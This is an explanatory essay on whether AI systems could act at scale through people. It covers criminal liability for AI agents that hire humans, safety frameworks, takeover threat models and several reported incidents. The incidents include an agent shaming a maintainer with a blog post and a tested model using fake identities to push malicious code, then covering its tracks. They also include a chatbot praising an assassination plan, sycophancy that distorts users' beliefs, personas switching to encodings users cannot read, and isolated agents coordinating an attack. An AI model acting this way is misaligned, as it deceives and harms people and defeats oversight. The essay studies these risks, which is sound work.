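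Most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as an act. English law therefore recognises the "innocent agent", a person who unknowingly carries out a crime for someone else. In the sixteenth-century case of Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but the wife was innocent because she didn't know about the poison.

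If an AI agent hires people to carry out parts of a crime, there may be nobody to convict. The law treats the agent as software, which can't have a guilty mind. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and finds out weeks later that it has hired people to set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user asked for something lawful, the developer didn't foresee the crime, and each helper did a small, lawful task.

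Krook considers whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired helper would be criminally liable in five situations, and concludes that the agent would not be liable in any of them.

| Situation | User | Developer | Hired helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks the law while pursuing a lawful goal | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on what they knew |
| The user orders a crime | Liable | Possibly, for negligence | Depends on what they knew |
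| Nobody can identify the user | Not liable in practice | Unlikely | Depends on what they knew |
| Several users give instructions | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on what they knew |
| Agents give instructions to other agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on what they knew |

Of 20 outcomes, Krook counts one where someone is clearly liable, ten that depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine where a party escapes liability. The last number makes the gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine are the AI agent, counted once for each situation. The first and third situations are more worrying. In the first, the helper at the bottom is the only party a court could convict. In the third, the only other candidate is the developer, whom Krook thinks unlikely to be liable. Krook points out that the helper may also be the only person the police can find,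 which would create a strong reason to prosecute the helper.

In another respect, the gap may be somewhat wider than he says. He writes that a user who orders one crime is also liable for a larger one of the same kind if the user foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that test in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence that someone intended to assist or encourage the crime.

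Krook rejects the idea of punishing AI agents, since anyone can open a new account or start a new copy. He also doubts that a human could approve every decision when agents make hundreds of them. His proposals are aimed at the people around the agent:

- Users would be liable for dangers that are common knowledge, whatever they intended, much as the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable if it escapes. Knowingly getting round an AI system's safeguards in order to do harm would be a crime in itself.
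- Courts could infer a developer's state of mind from its policies and testing, as Australian courts already do with companies. Developers would also be strictly liable for harm to society at large, as chemical manufacturers are for leaks.
- Hired helpers would have to take reasonable care, for example by refusing to accept a large and unexplained transfer of money.

The last proposal, a duty of care for workers, would matter most to a system that depends on unwitting helpers. A helper who knows nothing is safe from liability, so she has little reason to ask questions, although a court may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A duty of care would give her a reason to ask, and every question makes a secret plan harder to run. But it seems unfair to require a worker to take care with AI agents when the website tells her that her employer is human. It would make more sense to require accurate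 labels first, as Mehta and Deshkumar recommend.

Krook argues that relatively simple agents can already commit physical crimes through the people they hire. That is plausible for a single errand, such as getting someone to break a window. The pyramid scheme is much harder, because the agent has to found a company, keep accounts and organise regular meetings, and no agent has been shown to do all this without help. There is also usually someone to hold responsible, because most agents on RentAHuman, as JURIST notes, work for a company or developer that connected them to the site.

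### What held the agents back

These agents had little trouble getting people to work for them, since payment was enough for most and curiosity was enough for some volunteers. Transferring the money was also easy, apart from some trouble on RentAHuman, but in every case a person or company had supplied it. Fifty helpers at 25 dollars each cost only 1,250 dollars, which an agent could take from a careless user's account. A site manager's wages and the rent for his building would soon exceed that, and an agent might not be able to earn the money itself. Claudius couldn't at first make a profit selling snacks.

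The agents mostly failed at checking and planning. They paid before testing the result, relied on accounts and mailing lists that didn't exist, and forgot what a business needs from one day to the next. An ordinary café manager would have avoided nearly all of these mistakes, so they don't suggest that managing people requires superior intelligence. But the mistakes concerned bread, minimum wages, discounts and a dozen other subjects, and no single skill would have prevented them all, which suggests that managing people requires a broad range of skills.

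Small errors matter more as the work goes on. Suppose that an agent makes 50 decisions a week and gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. The chance of a week without a mistake is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

If the people around it catch nine mistakes out of ten, the chance of a week without an uncorrected mistake rises to

0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

This may be why an agent can run a café tolerably well but would probably fail in an empty building. Better models will make fewer mistakes, and the second phase of Project Vend suggests that improvement can be quick. The models in the best-documented trials are already old. But an agent with a secret plan would get less help from its staff than Mona did. The baristas could deal with the missing bread because they knew what a café was for, whereas staff can't correct a plan they don't know about.

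## Reported cases of AI systems influencing people to act

Some AI agents hire strangers, but people have also acted on an AI system's behalf, or come under pressure to do so, without being offered money. Some of these cases involve agents trying to complete a task, and others involve chatbots that mostly responded to what their users wrote.

### Two maintainers who refused

Anyone can suggest changes to open-source software, and a maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, decides which to accept. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, rejected a change suggested by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Willison (2026) describes the change as a minor potential performance improvement. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code.

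The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh (2026) reprints the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, along with the file that gave the agent its personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and "Don't be an asshole". The operator claims to have supervised the agent with little more than messages of five to ten words, and not to have ordered the post or read it before it appeared.

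Nobody can verify whether the agent acted without direction. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that it wrote and published the post on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that the author was a human pretending to be an AI. The code suggestion, the attack and a later apology all appeared within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts came too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. One reader still suspected that a human was using the agent to play a role, because the attack didn't sound like the rest of its blog. If the explanation Shambaugh thinks most likely is right, the agent was trying to get its code accepted and turned to public pressure when an ordinary request failed.

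In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes how seven models tried to solve computer security challenges on simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and given the agents access to the internet. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

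In the most serious episode, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. But it says several cases came close to causing harm, and that people's vigilance prevented it, not a technical barrier.

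The agent was pursuing the goal AISI had given it, which was to solve the challenge. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs a faulty prompt led it to conclude that no solution existed within the intended limits, but it also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain whether the agent knew that the people were real. Most of what is known comes from AISI's own account, since AISI declined to give Scientific American an interview and is still arranging an independent review.

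Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included at least one unsanctioned action. These runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left behind, a simple form of coordination that no human had arranged.

Both agents could research a person and write to them fluently, and Mythos 5 could also cover its tracks, so neither was limited to persuasion. They failed against people who routinely review code from strangers and could examine what they were asked to approve. Such reviewers are hard to deceive, but humans have done it before. In 2024 a programmer discovered malicious code in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Somebody calling himself Jia Tan had added it after spending more than two years gaining the trust of the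 tool's overworked maintainer, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer to share control. The method that Mythos 5 tried over a few days can therefore work with human-level intelligence, at least for someone with enough patience.

### A chatbot that agreed with an assassin

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, got into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. That month he had exchanged thousands of messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created in the chatbot app Replika. Krook quotes some of them, but mistakenly places the attempt at Buckingham Palace. On 5 December Chail told Sarai he was an assassin, and it said it was impressed. When he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this "very wise". It also told him he would succeed, and reassured him when he doubted he could get in. According to Krook,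 the judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason Chail went ahead. He received a nine-year sentence in 2023.

Nothing suggests that the chatbot had a goal of its own. It agreed with a lonely user. Krook points out that a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime, because English law sets a very low threshold. Under a 1997 Court of Appeal case, it could be enough for a man to answer "oh goody" on hearing that someone intends to kill his wife. Encouraging a crime can therefore require hardly any ability, provided that someone else already has a plan.

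Chail had a plan before he downloaded Replika. Earlier in 2021, he had applied for police and military jobs that he hoped would bring him close to the royal family. He was also mentally ill. Sarai, his Replika chatbot, may have strengthened his resolve and did nothing to weaken it, but Chail chose the target, got the crossbow and found the way in.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting online, many under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

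Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for instance as a friend or companion, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Many users also objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over losing "a friend of my heart". But the posts Lai analysed came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings when they write for an audience.

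OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after restoring it and with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. The users had delayed the model's retirement, but even a much longer campaign didn't prevent it. OpenAI said that some users had needed more time to adapt, which suggests that it restored the model partly to make the change easier for its customers.

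GPT-4o's part in this is less clear. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its retirement. In CivAI's article *Parasitic AI* (March 2026), Adele Lopez quotes an OpenAI employee who received quite a few private messages asking for GPT-4o's return. GPT-4o had clearly written many of them, which he found "a bit hair raising". Still, people use chatbots to draft complaints, and a model can help with one without having a preference about its own future. Neither source gives evidence that GPT-4o set out to start a campaign.

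The campaign was useful to GPT-4o in the sense that it kept the model available. Its supporters used a hashtag to find each other and organize, and they decided for themselves what to demand, so the system didn't have to direct them.

### Personas that users pass on

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) examined hundreds and perhaps thousands of user accounts, mostly on Reddit. She found that from April 2025, a wave of users said their chatbot had "awakened" as a persona that claimed to be self-aware. The chatbot was nearly always ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o. These users gradually stopped posting about their earlier interests and wrote about the persona instead, and before long the chatbot was writing most of their posts.

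These users spread the personas by sharing what Lopez calls "seeds", prompts that lead another person's chatbot to adopt a similar persona. When she tried a few on a newer version of ChatGPT, about half worked. Users also made "spores", collections of information about one persona that allow another model to imitate it. Some founded online communities or campaigned for AI rights. In her later article for CivAI, Lopez says that about 30 per cent of cases involved a project of this kind. About half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting such material since GPT-4o's removal in August 2025.

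Lopez thinks the spread of these personas is probably mostly unplanned. Personas that get their users to post about them reach more people, whatever their purpose, much as chain letters do. But in one exchange, two personas switched to an encoding that their users presumably couldn't read, and their messages included a schedule for posting on social media and recruiting people. Other personas wrote plans for replacing human civilisation, which she found silly and unrealistic. *persona parasitology* also distinguishes what a persona intends from what makes the pattern spread. A persona might sincerely want peaceful coexistence and still be part of a pattern that exploits its users.

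One commenter objected to the word "parasitic", arguing that users who believe a sentient being is in trouble will naturally try to help it, which may be misguided but is still altruism. The commenter compared Lopez's account to describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them put up large buildings, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez agreed that many users acted out of altruism or curiosity, but thought the AI had also inflated their sense of self-importance.

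Whichever motive was stronger, these users differed from most of the helpers in earlier examples. The courier and the site manager work only for the money and don't care what happens to the system that pays them. Someone who believes a persona can suffer has a reason to protect it even when it hasn't asked.

Such beliefs can also end quickly. Lopez reports that some users recovered after their chatbot told them a lie that was too obvious. One person had believed for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious, until Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged ChatGPT's claims and ChatGPT abandoned them. This case slightly supports the proposal that AI systems should check each other, although Lopez also found that users could usually get other models to go along with their beliefs.

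### How common delusion and dependence are

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best data on how often people let a chatbot make judgements for them. The researchers, two of them at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to classify the conversations and checked a sample of the ratings against human judgements.

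The researchers looked for conversations in which Claude could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. They also looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief that Claude had confirmed, or sending a message that Claude had written and then saying "it wasn't me".

| What the classifier found | Share of conversations | Expected number in 100 million conversations |
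|---|---|---|
| User in a severely vulnerable state | about 1 in 300 | about 300,000 |
| Severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

The false beliefs usually started with the user, who brought a suspicion or a hope. Claude agreed with it emphatically, and the user built on the answer. Some of these users ended relationships, moved home or confronted people they thought were conspiring against them, and most still held the belief at the end of the conversation. Conversations with the potential to distort beliefs or decisions were more likely to show signs of actual harm when the user was attached to Claude or treated it as an authority.

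Users also rated such conversations more positively than average. A company that trains its models on ratings like these might therefore make them more agreeable in a harmful way, without any intent by the company or the model.

These figures are rates per conversation, so a few heavy users could account for many of the cases. They also exclude anyone who acted on Claude's advice without mentioning it later in the same conversation, so the last two rows are probably too low. In a separate set of conversations that users submitted as feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the kind of person who sends feedback may have changed.

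In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT made worse, because any population that large includes many who are unwell or lonely.

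### Whether the chatbots caused it

Several of these cases are known only because they were extreme. Newspapers covered Chail because he went after the Queen with a crossbow, and had no reason to cover people who told a chatbot about a violent fantasy and then did nothing. Lopez searched for people who posted about awakened personas, so she couldn't say how many others met such a persona and lost interest. AISI and Sharma and colleagues also counted the uneventful cases, which made up 112 of AISI's 122 runs and more than 99.9 per cent of the conversations with Claude. These results are reassuring about the typical user, but a plan that relies on directing people may need only a few unusual users, as a fraud does.

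Many of those affected were also vulnerable beforehand. The strongest predictors Lopez noticed were psychedelic or heavy cannabis use, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism, though she also found successful software developers among those affected. Someone who is becoming ill may talk to a chatbot for hours because of the illness, in which case the same things might have happened without the chatbot. None of these studies had a control group that could rule this out.

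The timing gives some evidence that the chatbots contributed. Lopez found almost no cases of this pattern before January 2025. Cases rose sharply around the start of April, soon after an update to GPT-4o, and declined after OpenAI removed the model in August. Illness alone would not explain why cases rose and fell with these changes. But seeds and posts from other users were also spreading in those months, so the model may have started the pattern and people then kept it going among themselves.

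Prior vulnerability affects how useful such people would be to an AI system. A person in a crisis may take serious risks for it, but would probably make a poor site manager and might not keep a secret. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* takes "AI psychosis" as clear evidence that existing systems can manipulate people, and supposes that more neurotypical people will become susceptible as models get smarter. That is possible, but Lopez's accounts can't show it. The commenter who doubted that engineers and security experts would fall for a chatbot also noticed that the people who seemed most attached to one were mostly older and about 80% women.

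### Costly action without a plan

Compared with the ILOVEYOU worm, the chatbot cases are better evidence that a system can have large effects without general intelligence. The worm got one click from each person, while Sarai and the Reddit personas were part of the reason that people took serious risks or worked for weeks. There is no evidence that either needed a plan to have this effect. In 2021, Replika could do little more than hold a friendly conversation. The users supplied the rest, including the target, the technical work and the contacts with other users.

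The users' planning also limits what a system could achieve in this way, because their actions followed their own purposes or their own idea of what the chatbot wanted. Sarai agreed with Chail, but there is no reason to think it could have talked him into attacking somebody else or renting a server room. By contrast, Mythos 5 was pursuing a specific result, which required it to research people, plan and respond to setbacks.

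A broadly able system might combine the two and direct people who were already attached to it. If one in a thousand of the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's estimate would make a serious sacrifice for ChatGPT, that would be 1,200 people, far more than the server room plan requires. But most of them don't know each other, and a model in one conversation ordinarily can't see the others. A system would have to find the right people, give them compatible tasks and keep them from comparing their experiences in public, where most of the known cases came to light. The agents in AISI's test got round part of this problem by leaving each other messages on a public website, and the personas' users set up communities where chatbots could exchange text. Lopez found that the personas were generally friendly towards each other's plans, but each tended to invent its own.

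## What official and expert assessments treat as necessary

Research institutes and AI companies have to decide which abilities would make a system dangerous so they can test for them before anything goes wrong. Most mention influence over people, but they disagree about whether it is dangerous by itself or only in combination with other abilities.

### RAND's four requirements

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

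They worked through three threats. The table combines Vermeer's account with passages in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Threat | Where people come in | Main obstacle to extinction | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | A system could use disinformation to convince leaders that a strike was necessary, or show them false technical data | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone or contaminate all farmland | No plausible route to extinction |
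| Engineered pathogens | A system would need human helpers or very capable robots to make and spread them | Communities would isolate themselves, and the system would have to reach them | The team could not rule it out |
| Powerful greenhouse gases | A system would have to organise large-scale production and hide its purpose | Making a few hundred megatons without anyone noticing | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

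Extinction is a very demanding standard. In a world of 8.1 billion people, a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of them would leave

8,100,000,000 × 0.0001 = 810,000

survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover.

The team concluded that a system would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
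- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

RAND therefore treats persuasion as necessary but far from sufficient. The team doesn't specify how persuasive the system must be. Their list more clearly implies that the system would need a broad range of abilities, since one that could only talk could not organise chemical production or keep its own servers running after the engineers had died.

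The requirements are different for smaller effects, because a system could achieve more of a less ambitious aim by influencing people. To control a state, for example, a system could still rely on its human maintainers and gain access to weapons, banks and power stations through the people who run them.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, makes a related objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that people who take power by force seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.013 per cent of the population. An AI system that gained control in this way could then take as long as it needed to pursue any other goals.

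The percentage is misleading, because the Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded it and was threatening to bomb more cities. The occupation that followed supports the objection better, because the occupiers governed largely through Dutch civil servants who stayed in their posts. An AI system without an army would have to get that sort of cooperation by other means. The Observatory suggests that it could spread false beliefs through the media, or steal money from banks and hire people, but admits that this is speculative.

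One reader replied that RAND had deliberately studied only extinction, so the Observatory was criticising it for not answering a different question. That defence is fair, but it also means that RAND's scepticism about extinction gives little reassurance about takeover.

### Why Google added manipulation and OpenAI dropped persuasion

AI companies publish frameworks that list which abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to an extent that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls this threshold exploratory because research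 on the subject is new.

Google treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which somebody uses a model to harm others. It defines each threshold as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable routes. This implies that a model good enough at manipulating people might need few other abilities, as long as its user has an aim and can do the planning. Google therefore comes close to saying that a narrow system would be enough to cause severe harm, but only as somebody's tool.

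Google has a separate threshold for a model that acts against its developer. It concerns stealth (getting round basic oversight) and situational awareness (finding and using relevant facts about the model's deployment). A model reaches this threshold when Google can no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, it could significantly undermine human control. The definition doesn't mention persuasion, though talking an employee into switching off a monitoring program would presumably count as getting round oversight. A test that involved only computers would miss this.

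Google DeepMind (2026) tests for manipulation in experiments with human participants. These measure efficacy, meaning how well a model changes beliefs and behaviour, and propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative techniques. Those described earlier, with Gemini 3 Pro, involved small bonuses and petitions, but the threshold concerns severe harm, so someone has to judge what the results imply about severe harm. Google acknowledges that its risk assessments will often be partly subjective.

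OpenAI went the other way. Its first framework, a trial version from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a danger has to meet five criteria before the company tracks it:

1. There is a plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm.
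2. OpenAI can measure the ability.
3. The harm would be severe, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly prevent or repair it.

OpenAI writes in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria, but doesn't specify which ones it fails. The last two are the most likely, because propaganda and fraud are old, and their damage usually builds slowly enough for people to respond. OpenAI adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It says it now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

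Google makes much the same observations. It argues against requiring very expensive security for persuasive models because manipulation causes harm more slowly and social defences are available. The companies seem to disagree more about whether a slow danger belongs on the list than about the danger itself.

OpenAI doesn't track persuasion by itself, but its framework still covers influence over people as part of "long-range autonomy", which the company is studying. This is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions that amounts to a serious threat, such as a cyberattack. The definition includes successful social engineering "when needed". Treating social engineering as one of the abilities a dangerous agent might need is close to the view that a plan carried out by people requires a broad range of abilities.

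OpenAI has classed long-range autonomy only as a research subject and has set no thresholds for it. The online commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects to this and to the removal of persuasion. It argues that autonomy is developing too quickly to leave untracked, and that defending only against dangers you can describe in detail is hopeless. The second argument is especially strong for persuasion, since nobody can list in advance everything a persuaded person might do. But a company that can't describe a danger will also struggle to say when a model has become too dangerous to release.

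In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to designate Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. For a model capable of long-range autonomy, the 2025 rules require a report on safeguards against the model itself, as well as against malicious users.

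Anthropic took a position between the two. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but considered the ability too poorly understood to make commitments about it. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, so this describes only its earlier view. In 2024, the policies of all three companies covered threats such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

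### Abilities needed for loss of control

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an official scientific consensus on these questions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries nominate members of its advisory panel. The first full edition, from January 2025, listed abilities that researchers thought might allow an AI system to escape human control. These included persuading people, working out what they believe and intend, planning and acting autonomously, evading oversight, hacking, and copying itself to other computers.

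The 2026 edition came out in February. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), its experts concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They treated manipulation as a separate and more immediate risk. In experiments, AI-written content could change beliefs about as well as human-written content, but the experts found that AI was not yet widely used for manipulation in the real world. The debaters study, published later that year, would probably have led them to describe AI's persuasive ability more strongly.

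TakeoverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* is one of the few assessments built around a takeover through influence over people. The system in its scenario needs long-term planning as well as communication and social engineering. The site's creators make the fairly weak claim that such scenarios become possible once AI systems have the abilities on their list, and don't predict that they will happen.

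### Surveys and a crisis exercise

Surveys show that many experts worry about AI manipulation, but not what they think it could achieve. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for a study published in 2024, and nearly four in five thought that large-scale manipulation of public opinion by AI systems deserved substantial or extreme concern over the following 30 years. A researcher could give that answer out of concern about rigged elections, without believing that an AI system could run a company by directing its staff.

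Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are even less helpful. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10 to 20 per cent and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 per cent. Hinton says anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. Each estimate also covers every route to disaster, so two people who both say 15 per cent may disagree about whether a system would need human helpers.

RAND has also tested how officials might respond to a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Robot Insurgency" scenario in which participants played advisers to the American president after a major cyberattack. About a week later in the game, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through the world's computer networks for no known reason. Above all, the participants wanted quick analysis of AI and cyberattacks, infrastructure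 that could withstand them, and a detailed plan prepared before the crisis.

Such an exercise can show that a government is unprepared, but not that the crisis is likely, because the designers decided what the agents could do. They also chose to make the crisis a cyberattack. If the agents had worked through hired helpers instead, the participants might have asked for payment records from banks and job sites, and for a way to warn people who were unknowingly working for the agents.

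All these assessments depend on judgement about events that nobody has observed, but some parts are more reliable than others. The number of nuclear warheads and the area of the world's farmland are known, so other researchers can check RAND's reasoning about them. The claim that a system would need to persuade people comes from imagining how a plan would go, and RAND may have overlooked a plan that doesn't need people, or one that needs them for nearly everything.

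### How current systems compare

Most of these lists include long-term planning, and the best-known measurements of something similar come from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. It was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

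Half the time isn't often enough for a secret plan. Suppose that a system has a time horizon of 16 hours and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then

0.5^(*t*/16)

| Length of the task in human working time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 99% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (one week) | 18% |
| 160 hours (four weeks) | 0.1% |

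The assumption is crude. An agent that notices a mistake can often try again, which would make the longer tasks easier than the table suggests. A plan that works through people also involves a lot of waiting. Renting and equipping a server room might take three months but need only a week's work from whoever organises it. On the other hand, software tasks of this kind have clear goals, and nobody involved gets suspicious or steals the equipment, so a system might do much worse at a week of managing people than at a week of programming. The agents that ran shops and cafés made many mistakes that a programming test wouldn't reveal.

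There is newer evidence that AI agents can coordinate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The International AI Safety Report came out before the attack, so its conclusion about existing systems doesn't account for it.

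The agents had worked together on a difficult task that no human had assigned them, which few people would have expected two years earlier. But they were directing each other rather than people, and their target was a computer system. The abilities that would make an AI agent good at carrying out a plan through people may also let it avoid relying on them, for example by hacking into a system instead of deceiving an employee who has access to it.

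### Which abilities to watch

Leading AI companies already sell agents that can write, program, search the web, spend money and converse on almost any subject. These agents are unreliable over long periods, but they are not narrow. The models that out-argued the debaters can also write a business plan. Whether a narrow system could cause large effects therefore matters less for forecasting, and someone predicting the next few years should mostly consider systems that have some of every ability on the lists.

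The breadth question still matters for deciding what to restrict. If a plan carried out by people needs planning, memory, money and persuasion, then taking away any one of them could stop it. Without making the model any less persuasive, a company could limit how long an agent works without review or require a person's approval before it opens a bank account or signs a contract, and banks and job sites could check who is behind a payment.

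If persuasion alone were enough, these measures would achieve much less, and somebody would have to restrict persuasive ability itself. That would be very difficult, because anyone can run a fairly persuasive small model on a laptop without a company's supervision. If a model persuades mainly by giving people facts, it would also be hard to make it less persuasive without making it worse at explaining.

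Google's separate threshold makes most sense for misuse, where a propagandist or fraudster does the planning and needs only a persuasive tool. OpenAI includes social engineering in long-range autonomy, which fits an agent that carries out its own plan. The chatbot that encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail fits neither description very well, because nobody was using it to manipulate him and there is no sign that it had a plan.
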